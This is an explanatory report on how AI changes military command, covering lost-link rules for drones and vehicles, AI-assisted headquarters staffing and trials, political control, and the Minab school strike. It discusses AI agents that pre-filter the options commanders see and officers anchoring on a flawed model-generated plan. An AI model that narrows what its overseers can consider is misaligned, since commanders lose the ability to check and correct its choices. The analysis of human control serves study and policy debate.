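Armies plan several means of communication in order of preference, often a primary, an alternate, a contingency and an emergency one. NATO C2COE says Russian forces switch between them well under pressure, and expects Svod to lose much of its advantage if jamming cuts its data. Before a machine sets off, the leader has to choose whether it will stop, continue within limits or take orders from another leader if every means of communication fails.

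Stopping when the control link is lost is the easiest rule to write and check. It suits an armed vehicle that needs approval to fire, because an unattended gun that does nothing is safer for civilians and friendly troops. But a vehicle that stops on a track blocks whoever is behind it, and if it is carrying a casualty, that person may die. A drone can hover only until its battery runs down, and if it flies home it may lead the enemy to its crew. A better order names a place to stop, such as the nearest cover off the road. If a unit's vehicles always stop, an enemy who learns the rule can also halt them all by jamming.

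A machine needs two kinds of limit to continue safely when it loses contact. It may exceed some limits, such as journey time, when the purpose of the task clearly requires it. Others, such as unit boundaries, no-fire areas and the need for approval to shoot, must hold whether or not the link works. If losing contact gave a weapon more freedom to fire, the enemy could bring that about by jamming the link.

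A drone's permission to continue after losing its link can be narrow. With some attack drones in Ukraine, the pilot selects a vehicle on the screen, and if jamming cuts the video seconds later, the drone steers itself over the last stretch to that vehicle. This is quite different from a drone searching for its own target after losing its link, even if both use the same recognition software.

Handing control to another leader keeps a person in charge if somebody nearby still has contact with the machine. The new leader needs the access codes, the original order and the authority to change it. A neighbouring unit might see the vehicle on a shared map such as Svod, but would still need all three. The machine should obey one leader at a time, and the transfer should take effect only when the new leader acknowledges it. Otherwise, two people may give conflicting orders, or each may assume that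 the other is in charge.

If the platoon leader is killed, command passes to the next soldier, who needs the same codes and has to know what the machines are doing. It should not pass to the software that has been suggesting routes. Soldiers might also resist being commanded by software. Hepworth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lushenko and Sparrow in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy with machines under human direction than with machines that directed soldiers.

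Units also need a rule for when a lost link is restored. An order sent at 14:02 and delivered at 14:20 could direct a vehicle back to a position the platoon has since abandoned. Each order should therefore carry an expiry time, and a machine that regains contact should report its position and what it has done, then wait for the leader to confirm or replace its task.

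## Headquarters at the operational level

A headquarters that runs a campaign has hundreds of officers, each of whom knows part of the situation, and it needs hours or days to turn what they know into a plan. A corps headquarters, for example, commands several divisions and has to plan next week's operation while it fights today's. Most of the evidence that AI can make such a headquarters faster and smaller comes from exercises and two-week trials, so the numbers need careful reading before anyone uses them to cut posts.

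### Work that moves and work that stays

Suppose a corps wants to send a division across a river in two days. Fuel reports arrive from dozens of units in different formats, and some are hours old. Logistics officers combine the reports, update their running estimate, calculate how far the division can drive before it refuels, and help draft several courses of action, the plans from which the commander will choose. Software can now do much of this. It can merge the reports, recalculate the estimate whenever a new report arrives, and produce plans that stay within the fuel limit.

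The staff still has to persuade a neighbouring division to lend its fuel trucks, which may force that division to cancel an attack of its own. Someone has to judge whether the crossing is worth the likely casualties, and the commander makes the decision and is accountable for the result.

In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) propose shrinking the part of headquarters work that produces information, starting with intelligence summaries and running estimates, while leaving largely intact the part that coordinates the information and is accountable for it. This split is difficult because one officer often does both. A captain who compiles fuel returns by hand learns which battalion always reports late, and uses that knowledge when somebody asks for trucks.

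Staffs also build shared understanding through routines other than confirmation and back briefings. In *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) argue that staffs developed habits such as repetition and group discussion for this purpose, and warn that new technology often replaces them. A headquarters that receives a finished plan in a minute saves hours of work, but its officers miss what they would have learned in those hours about why the plan takes the form it does.

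Col. John Ohlund, who directs the US Air Force team behind several trials of planning software, points out in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that an air battle manager has no authority to use a space or cyber weapon and instead prepares the options for a general. Ohlund wants computers to do that preparation, which would leave people to do less of the coordinating and more of the choosing.

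### Maven and the Agent Network

The Maven Smart System is now the main US software for this level of command. It highlights possible targets and carries requests from analysts to firing units. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has added many since. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May in *Written Statement for the Record* that Maven had more than 50,000 users. The Pentagon is making Maven a permanent programme for the whole department.

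Officials differ widely on how much time Maven saves. Stanley, drawing on the war with Iran, credits Maven and a companion data platform with cutting targeting from "days into seconds", but also says that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region fell from weeks to hours. In May 2025 Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, director of the agency then running Maven, said that one targeting cell had cut its time from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). These claims could all be true if they refer to different stages of targeting. Whitworth specified that his covered the time from sensing a target to engaging it. A headquarters needs to know which stage became faster before it changes its staffing, because software that finds vehicles faster does not shorten the legal adviser's work.

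The Agent Network, launched in June 2026, starts work without being asked. Its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Stanley's office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The project builds on the work of Palantir, Maven's main contractor, and uses software from Lumbra, a smaller company, to coordinate the agents.

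The department says that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The commander still decides, but can choose only from the options on the screen. When agents reduce thousands of reports to a few options, they determine what the commander never considers and when the commander looks at a problem. Staff officers used to do that filtering, and a commander could ask them what they had left out. The department promises rigorous testing, but its announcement gave no performance figures. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reported continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents. A sensible precaution would be for an officer to regularly read a sample of what the agents discarded.

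### Twenty people or two thousand

The best-known claim about staffing comes from the 18th Airborne Corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using the software matched the performance of the US cell that handled time-critical targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Such targets may move or disappear within minutes. Many regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in US military history, and it "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". Taken at face value, the comparison implies that the software reduced the staff needed by about 99%.

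The two figures seem to count different things. The 20 people sat in the corps's cell, while the wording for 2003 suggests a much larger organisation supporting a cell. A comparable total for the corps would also include the people who operate the satellites, the analysts at other agencies who supply data, and engineers from at least 21 companies, but nobody has published one.

The conditions also differed, since the 2003 cell worked day and night through a war against an enemy who was trying to hide, while Scarlet Dragon uses simulations and then live fire at practice targets. Probasco does not say how the corps measured "performance", so the match could be in the number of targets handled, the time each one took or something else. Her interviewees had helped to build or run the system.

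Col. Joe O'Callaghan, who led Maven's development at the corps and has since retired, gave a less dramatic ratio on a podcast. He said staff had used Maven to plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower, according to Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by The Economist. Planning a campaign is different work from running a targeting cell, so his figure neither confirms nor contradicts the first claim.

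Maven probably saves a great deal of labour, since it removes much of the searching, copying and telephoning. But a commander can't work out from either ratio how many posts to keep. To find out, an army would have to give an old-style staff and a Maven staff the same targets, count the hours everyone contributed, including people outside the headquarters, and compare mistakes as well as speed.

### A thousand decisions an hour

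To meet the Army's goal of 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, a cell of 20 people could spend an average of 72 seconds of one person's time on each decision, compared with 3.6 seconds for one person working alone. If the six targeting steps take equal shares of the cell's 72 seconds, each gets 12 seconds.

If a single officer has to approve all 1,000 cases in an hour, that officer has 3.6 seconds for each, and the other 19 people cannot help. At 30 seconds per case, an officer can approve 120 an hour, so approving all 1,000 within the hour would take nine officers working without a break.

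The goal looks more reasonable if most decisions are dismissals. Suppose analysts reject 900 objects and send 100 to the approving officer, who has 36 seconds for each. That is enough time to look at an image but hardly enough to question it. Analysts also need time to dismiss objects properly, because a wrong dismissal can leave an enemy rocket launcher free to fire.

Both Probasco and Whitworth speak of units making these decisions, so the army may not intend one cell to make them all. If 50 firing units shared 1,000 decisions an hour, each would make 20, or one every three minutes. But the corps would then have handed approval down to the units, and it would need a way to stop two of them from shooting at the same target or at each other's troops. An army that adopts the goal should therefore say who approves, and how it will judge whether a decision was "high-quality".

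### What the Air Force trials measured

The US Air Force has published more detailed numbers from its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, known as DASH. In each two-week sprint in Las Vegas, software teams build tools alongside the air battle managers who will use them. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 kinds of decision, and each 2025 sprint focused on one of them. The results bear only indirectly on a corps staff that plans days ahead, because air battle managers direct aircraft during a fight and deal with problems that last minutes.

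| Trial | Task | People without the tools | With the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to a target | About 16 minutes, 3 options | About 8 seconds, 10 options |
| DASH 3, later in 2025 | Draft courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under 1 minute, best tool 97% viable |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identify, match and plan in sequence | 50 to 60 minutes for one tasking | Five or six taskings in that time |

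In DASH 2, six companies and one Air Force team built software to rank the weapons available against a target. Developers watched crews work unaided, then tested their tools in 45-minute simulations. The sprint ended by comparing crews with and without the software. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported recommendations in under ten seconds, 30 times as many options and accuracy similar to people's.

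The table's DASH 2 figures come from Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on Ohlund's team, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. They imply a 120-fold gain in speed and about three times as many options. Ohlund reported a 16-fold gain in speed and a 30-fold gain in options, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). A battle manager told the same outlet that the unaided process took about 10 minutes. The three may have been describing different tools or different parts of the task. The software was much faster in all the accounts, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

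Officials also disagreed about the quality of the software's plans. Claude said they "weren't necessarily completely viable". A tool might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. He blamed the short development time and expected people to keep checking the plans for the foreseeable future. Ohlund stressed that the software made errors about as often as people did. Both could be right, because Claude was judging the plans against a commander's needs and Ohlund against the work of tired crews.

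Even if software and a human crew make errors at the same rate, the software's output takes more checking when it contains far more options. Two companies' tools each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If three in ten options are faulty, a crew that thinks of three has about one to reject, while a list of 300 has 90. But the tools ranked their answers, so a crew would read only the first few. It would therefore be useful to know how often the top option was sound, but the published results describe the output as a whole.

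Some users were poorly placed to check the tools' recommendations. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that the tools made him consider satellites and ships when he would normally have chosen an aircraft, but that he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems. The people who benefit most from a recommendation, because they would never have thought of it themselves, are also the least likely to notice when it is wrong.

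### The 97% and the 48%

For DASH 3, seven teams, again six from industry, were asked for tools that draft whole courses of action, such as moving aircraft to new bases or arranging a long-range strike with its tankers and jamming. American, Canadian and British operators took part. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account, reports that software took under a minute to produce courses of action that were 97% viable, while people took 19 minutes and theirs were 48% viable. Supporters of smaller staffs now quote this result more often than any other.

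The 97% figure is for the best tool, while the 48% figure describes typical human output. A fair test would compare the average tool with the average crew, or the best tool with the best crew. Henley gives no average for the seven tools and no score for the best crew.

The winning company had also prepared the data for its software. Ohlund told Breaking Defense (2026) that it had put all the data into a common form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written narratives. The human planners had to absorb a mass of new information, and some forgot or misremembered it under pressure, so their low score partly measures memory. The gap might have been smaller if the planners had received a well-organised briefing or the software had been given raw reports. In a real headquarters, people or other software must prepare the data every day, and this is much of the work that armies hope to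 cut.

The scenario was easier than war in other respects. The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers announced airfield closures and delays manually. They saw no hallucinations, which are false or irrelevant outputs from a language model. One operator, First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, said some of the plans were "about 80% solutions", good starting points that still needed work.

The time an officer spends checking and finishing a plan reduces the time that software saves. If software drafts a plan in one minute and an officer needs nine to check and finish it, a job that takes 19 minutes without software takes ten, which is nearly twice as fast. An officer who skips this work finishes 19 times as fast but accepts any errors in the plan.

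DASH 3 shows that software can propose workable plans for a well-defined problem faster than people can, and the tools have had another year to improve. But DASH 3 is not evidence that a headquarters could remove the people who define the problem.

### The 2026 trials

In May 2026 the Air Force combined three tools in a trial called MASH. One identified objects, the second matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and the third drafted courses of action. Different companies built the tools, and government software passed data between them. Capt. Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the tools it completed five or six. The team had also practised for a week by then, which may explain part of the improvement. Ohlund's team was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop reported the result.

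Errors accumulate when tools are linked. If each of three tools is right nine times in ten and their errors are independent, all three are right about 73% of the time. A crew that checks only the final plan may not notice that the first tool misidentified the target, because the plan can still look sensible.

Another DASH in July 2026 put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew and changed the rules of engagement during the scenario. Researchers compared runs with and without the companies' tools. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes a scientist as saying that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's mental resources. The article gives no figures for speed, quality or workload, so the 2025 results remain the most detailed.

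### When the machine's plan comes first

Wargames at the US Army War College show that a staff given a plausible plan early can build on it before noticing that it cannot work. In July 2025, a team of officers on a course for senior Army staffs asked Donovan, a military system running the language model GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan ignored resource limits but looked sound, and the team built on it. Half an hour into play, they realised that it could not work. One member still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) say in *AI Command and Staff* that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

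The team had anchored on the plan, meaning the first proposal shaped its later thinking. In a second exercise, students wrote US policy responses to a Chinese cyberattack, and neither they nor the model mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent and are too weak a basis for reorganising staffs.

That conclusion goes further than two classroom exercises can support, and Wilcox and Metcalf partly concede this by calling their evidence anecdotal. The students missed Taiwan too. GPT-4o also dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current models, so a newer one might well have caught both omissions. Anchoring is the more lasting problem because it concerns the officers. A plan from a better model will contain fewer obvious faults, and a team will have less reason to keep considering its own alternative. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend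 that people work on the problem themselves before they consult the software, which takes little effort.

### Three designs for a smaller staff

Benjamin Jensen, who studies military innovation, argues in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025) that headquarters have grown so large that adding people brings diminishing returns. Coordination explains part of this, because 20 people form 190 possible pairs who might need to talk, and 200 people form 19,900. Armies divide staffs into sections to avoid most of those conversations, but then need meetings to coordinate the sections.

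In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a 2025 report for the think tank CSIS, Jensen and Strohmeyer trace the present staff structure to Napoleon and propose three replacements for it.

| Design | What people do | What AI agents do | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | Small teams in each section review their agent's work | One agent for each section, such as intelligence or logistics, exchanges results with the others | Broken links between agents, or sections that reach conflicting decisions |
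| Relational | The commander, or a few officers, choose between complete plans | Rival groups of agents each draft a complete plan | A commander who is inexperienced, overloaded or dead |
| Adaptive | A small staff works with a planning agent and revises plans as events change | Planning agents draft, and operations agents correct the drafts using supply levels and estimates of enemy movement | Late or false feedback |

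The weakness in the last row is an inference from how the design works. A single task, such as defending a river line, shows the differences more clearly. In a Networked Staff, an intelligence team and its agent predict where the enemy will cross, and the artillery section's agent uses their prediction to propose targets. In a Relational Staff, the commander tells one group of agents to plan a defence in depth and another to plan an early strike, then compares the results. In an Adaptive Staff, officers develop the defence with a planning agent, and the plan changes as ammunition runs down or the enemy shifts.

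The Networked Staff departs least from present practice because it keeps the familiar staff sections. Those sections may also continue to work at different speeds. Canter (2026) warns in *Automating the Action Officer* that uneven automation puts teams that depend on each other out of sync. Jensen and Strohmeyer quote an account of a division whose main command post already often works faster than the supply and protection staff in other posts can support.

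Jensen and Strohmeyer prefer the Adaptive Staff, but the evidence for it is weak. They gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about 200 texts on doctrine, history and sociology, and asked them how each design would cope with a Chinese blockade, missile campaign and landing. The Adaptive Staff did best in the models' answers, and about ten experienced officers then discussed these answers in each of three workshops. Language models were therefore used to assess staffs built around language models. The report's claim that smaller staffs "consistently generated more viable options faster" describes this exercise, in which no staff of any size planned or fought anything.

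Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results "only illustrative" and ask for a long series of wargames between competing designs. The Pentagon's AI office, which wants to spread such software, supported the report. Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, and the researchers used its Donovan system. The three designs are still useful because a commander choosing among them must decide which people to keep: specialists who can check one function, a few generalists who can compare whole plans, or planners who stay with one plan as it changes.

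### What a small staff can lose

A smaller headquarters is harder for an enemy to find, but it loses more of its capability with each casualty. Richards and Arrington support smaller staffs but argue that spare people help a headquarters survive a cut network or the loss of a section chief in a crisis.

If each officer on a staff with seven functions has a one in ten chance of being killed, wounded or cut off, then with one officer per function there is a 52% chance that at least one function has nobody left. With two officers per function, the chance falls to about 7%. This assumes that the losses are independent, which holds only if the two officers work in different places, because two officers at the same table would probably die together.

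A cell of 20 working around the clock in 12-hour shifts has ten people on duty, or one or two for each of the seven functions, and fewer when someone is ill, asleep or travelling to see a subordinate commander. The Relational Staff carries the greatest risk, because Jensen and Strohmeyer expect China to use assassination and blackmail, as well as missiles, to target the few officers who choose between plans.

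The software can fail as well. Stanley told Congress that Iranian drones and missiles had targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war, and the Pentagon plans portable computing units that work without a network. If the software still fails, a crew working at DASH 2's unaided pace of 16 minutes per problem would get through fewer than four problems an hour, compared with the 20 or so that the software handled. A headquarters that has cut its staff to match the software needs an agreed list of the decisions it will stop making when the software is down.

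Spare officers add little if they all rely on the same software. Useful redundancy means a second officer who can do the job by hand, a second place to work from and a second source of information.

An army could use some of the posts that AI frees to staff a second headquarters. It could replace a headquarters of 60 people with two cells of 20 in separate places, each able to command the battle alone. This would save 20 posts instead of the 40 saved by keeping only one cell, and the two cells would have to coordinate their plans, but a single missile or severed cable would no longer stop the campaign.

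Richards and Arrington want the Pentagon to make one headquarters a testbed for new staff designs. Wilcox and Metcalf could reasonably accept such a trial, since they object to reorganising before the evidence exists. In *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (The Conversation, 2025), Jensen also calls for stress tests of AI-supported staffs under cyber and electronic attack. The trial should include such attacks and remove key officers without warning, because a test with no casualties and a working network will favour the smallest staff. The corps should keep the old posts filled until a smaller staff has passed that kind of test.

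## Strategic command and political control

The head of government, the defence minister and the most senior officers oversee the headquarters that run campaigns. They decide whether to fight and for what purpose, and they set the rules on what forces may attack and how much risk to civilians is acceptable. Few of them will ever use a targeting system themselves, but AI lower in the command chain still changes their work because it speeds up the events they direct and shapes the options they are given.

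### Less time and fewer options

In the opening phase of the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the attackers used Maven to help strike more than 900 targets in 12 hours, or about one every 48 seconds, according to de Roucy-Rochegonde (2026), in *L’Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?*. At that rate, forces would strike about a dozen other targets while a defence secretary spent ten minutes on a doubtful one. Leaders control such a campaign mainly through decisions they make beforehand, such as which kinds of target to allow and when to stop.

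The filtering that narrows a commander's choices also narrows a minister's, because the options that reach the top have already passed through several rounds of selection. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, argue that this constrains people's judgement even though they keep the formal authority to decide. They also worry that if leaders learn a strike's effects through the same data that led to the decision, they may infer success without observing it. A database that wrongly lists a building as a naval facility, for example, could record its destruction as that of a naval facility. The essay offers no measurements to support its argument, but a simple remedy would be to have someone report to the minister from sources outside the system.

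Live video that lets a general watch a platoon can also reach a minister. Military writers call a senior officer who uses it to direct tactical decisions a "tactical general". The opposite is the "strategic corporal", a junior soldier whose decision affects the whole war.

### Does AI centralise command?

Senior leaders used to delegate partly because they knew less than the officer on the spot. A shared digital picture weakens that reason and strengthens the case for centralisation. Common software also gives whoever controls its settings influence over every unit that uses it. Accidents can push authority upwards too, as in 2003, when the US Air Force took firing decisions away from Patriot batteries.

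The case for dispersing authority rests on speed and volume. No minister can review 75 targets an hour, so someone lower in the chain of command has to decide. Better information also makes junior officers more capable of deciding alone, and they may have to if jamming cuts communications.

In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), James Johnson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow to show why both local and central control have drawbacks. Perrow called a system complex if its parts interact in ways nobody expects, and tightly coupled if a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Complexity favours local decisions, because people nearby understand the problem best. Tight coupling favours central decisions, because the response must be fast and coordinated. A targeting network that feeds many headquarters from one database is arguably both complex and tightly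 coupled. A local officer can't see that the same wrong entry is misleading ten other units, while central commanders can't see what is happening at each site.

The Pentagon is putting its scattered drone programmes under one four-star Autonomous Warfare Command, due to start work by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's mission, as set out in the memo, is mostly to build and sustain uncrewed systems with industry. The change therefore centralises how the armed forces get drones, but gives little indication of who will decide to use them in battle.

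*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports, citing current and former officials, that the Trump administration lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force. This is the better evidence because it concerns the decision to attack, and it suggests that authority is being dispersed. However, the administration could have made this political choice without AI. Neither case shows that AI itself moves authority up or down the chain of command.

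Annett and Giordano suggest that authority also moves earlier, to the design and authorisation of a system. In that case, a minister who approves a weapon's limits has already made part of a decision that a corporal appears to make months later.

### Cheaper prediction and human judgement

The best-known argument that AI will make people more important in war comes from *Prediction and Judgment*, a 2022 article by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay. The article treats AI as a technology for prediction, which means using available data to fill in missing information. Identifying a shape as a tank and estimating where a convoy will be tonight are both predictions in this sense. Judgement means deciding what matters and how much, for instance whether destroying the convoy is worth the risk to a nearby village.

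When the price of something falls, demand rises for whatever people use with it, as when cheaper flights increase demand for hotels. Similarly, as AI makes prediction easier, good data and sound judgement should become more valuable. An army that can find 1,000 targets a day instead of ten has to decide far more often which ones are worth attacking.

Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that automation works best when the data are good and people can say clearly in advance what they want. These two conditions give four cases, shown here with examples.

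| | Clear judgement | Difficult judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Good data | Automate: shooting down a missile that is closing on a ship | Machine predicts and people decide: striking a well-observed headquarters near a hospital |
| Poor data | Automation is premature: attacking listed sites from old records | People decide: whether to go to war |

Strategic decisions fall mostly in the bottom-right box of the scheme, because wars between particular states are rare, which leaves few past cases to learn from, and because leaders disagree about what they want. The scheme is a sensible guide to where AI belongs, but using it requires knowing which box a decision is in. That can be hard to tell, since poor data can look exactly like good data on a screen.

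Johnson expects the line between machine prediction and human judgement to become increasingly blurred, and he thinks that confining AI to tactical decisions will do little to contain its strategic effects. Software that ranks plans, for example, must weight speed, cost and danger, and choosing those weights is a judgement. The general who picks the top plan may never learn what the weights were. The officers at the Army War College who built on a model's unworkable plan relied on a prediction to answer a question they should have judged themselves.

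Part of Johnson's argument is out of date. He claimed in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, that AI could not reliably help people understand a strategic situation. Today's models can summarise a crisis, argue both sides and point out gaps in a plan. But better models strengthen the argument about blurring, because a leader has more reason to accept their proposals.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's explanation of why judgement becomes more valuable is compatible with Johnson's explanation of why leaders may exercise less of it. Which effect is stronger depends partly on procedure. For example, a minister who states the aim and the acceptable harm before seeing any options makes that judgement without the software framing it.

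### The people who fit the system in

Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) argue in *Integrators at War* that the people who connect an AI system to an existing organisation have more responsibility than anyone notices. They call these people integrators and place them between the developers who build the system and the users who rely on it. They focus on the decision to go to war, where an AI system might do work that senior analysts do now.

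Integrators join the first discussions between political and military leaders and tell them what the technology can do. They help developers understand the setting and choose suitable data. After testing, they connect the system to other sources of intelligence, teach users to read its output, and later plan for its failure. At each step they make choices that a president will never see, such as which databases the system can search and whether users can dismiss a warning with one click. Müller and colleagues say that when something goes wrong, people tend to blame "design faults" or "user error" and overlook the integrators' work in between.

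Müller and colleagues use Japan's codes in the Second World War as one example. In 1942 American codebreakers suspected that the codeword AF meant Midway. They arranged a false message that the island was short of water, and the Japanese then reported that AF was short of water. Müller and colleagues blame poor integration, arguing that better-taught users would have changed their codewords. The example supports the view that sound tools can fail because of how people use them. It is weaker evidence for the influence of integrators as a group, because Müller and colleagues attribute the failure to them in hindsight.

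Integrators can also learn little from decisions to go to war. An army finds out that its cipher has been broken when the enemy acts on its messages. But if a government strikes first because software wrongly predicted an attack, nobody can be sure what would have happened had it not struck.

Suppliers can hold similar influence. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using the model in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. De Roucy-Rochegonde sees the refusal as a private firm's de facto veto over how a state uses a military capability. "Veto" is a strong word, because a government can buy another model,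 though replacing one built into a working system may take months.

### Maven and the school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 people killed, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave a figure of at least 175, and Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed.

The building once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The New York Times (2026) reported that the fence between them went up some time between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed that someone had removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances, marked out a sports field and painted the walls blue and pink.

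Maven was central to US targeting that day. It included Claude at the time and suggested roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. De Roucy-Rochegonde's figure of 900 refers to strikes over a shorter period. Neither figure shows how long anyone spent on a target. Armies normally prepare target lists for the opening of a war well in advance, so a strike every 48 seconds does not necessarily mean that officers approved strikes at that rate.

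Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation for the strike. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still coded the school as a military target when it passed the data to US Central Command. An analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the note went unseen because the systems that held the information were not connected. This failure of integration, in Müller and colleagues' sense, began years before the war.

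Other reports describe warnings that people did receive. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that the platform used to develop targets contained alerts about outdated intelligence, and that repeated warnings to recheck it were ignored for "expediency". Both accounts can be true if the alerts showed only that the record was old, while the 2019 note gave details of what had changed.

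The third explanation is over-reliance on AI. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan (2026) summarised Bloomberg's report in a partisan newsletter under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which presents one contributing cause as the only one. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site.

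Others defend the software. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quoted sources who blamed people. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reported that Palantir, Maven's contractor, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026). The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision. Palantir and Anthropic have an interest in their software not being blamed, and Petraeus was giving an opinion.

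The defence and the accusation are partly about different things. Software can work as designed and still recommend a school as a target if its records list the school as a naval base. The officer who makes the final decision may provide no real check if that record is the only evidence on the screen. Semafor makes a similar point about the reviewers, who had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. This kind of error can also happen without AI. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Washington said its databases still held the embassy's old address.

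AI's main effect may have come from the work it replaced. If analysts once spent hours on each target, one of them might have noticed a painted playground. The inquiry most needs to establish whether Maven removed that review or whether nobody would have done it anyway. The system's logs should show who opened which images and who dismissed the alerts.

Senior leaders had options that no operator had. Suppose an analyst needs half an hour to compare old and new images of a site. Checking 900 sites would take 450 hours, or 38 analysts working one 12-hour shift. A defence secretary can provide those analysts, or order that any target with old evidence be taken off the list until someone checks it. In 2025, the administration had instead ended a Pentagon programme to reduce civilian harm. The programme called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, and officials told Allam that its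 policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed.

The Pentagon has still not published the findings of the independent investigation it began in March, though they reached Central Command in April. An official said the later delay was because the failures went back years and involved several layers, according to a CNN report in the Egypt Independent. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that the results were still unreleased on 26 November. Until they are published, the detailed accounts come mostly from unnamed officials, some of whom may be protecting themselves or their agencies.

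### What US rules require of senior officials

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack.

Even specialists misstate whether the US directive on autonomous weapons requires a human in the decision to engage. In 2021 a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that policy required one, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* replied that he was "simply wrong". Annett and Giordano also write that the directive mandates human involvement in all engagements, which goes further than its text.

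For an autonomous weapon, meaning one that can select and engage targets without further human action once someone activates it, the directive gives senior officials these duties:

| Official | Duty |
|---|---|
| Under secretary for policy and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding |
| Under secretary for research and engineering | Joins them in the first approval |
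| Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | Joins them in the second approval |
| Deputy secretary of defense | May waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need |
| Heads of the military departments | Certify that operators are trained, and ensure legal review |
| Combatant commanders | Use the weapon only as designed, tested and approved |

Before a weapon is fielded, the reviewers must verify, among other things, that it was tested under realistic conditions and that users can understand its controls. A substantial change to the algorithms or intended targets requires a new review. The directive exempts some weapons, including supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against incoming missiles.

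Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, are also exempt from senior review. According to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), some could run fully autonomously and are classed as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The directive forbids changing how such a weapon operates without approval, but a commander under pressure could make the change faster than three officials could review it.

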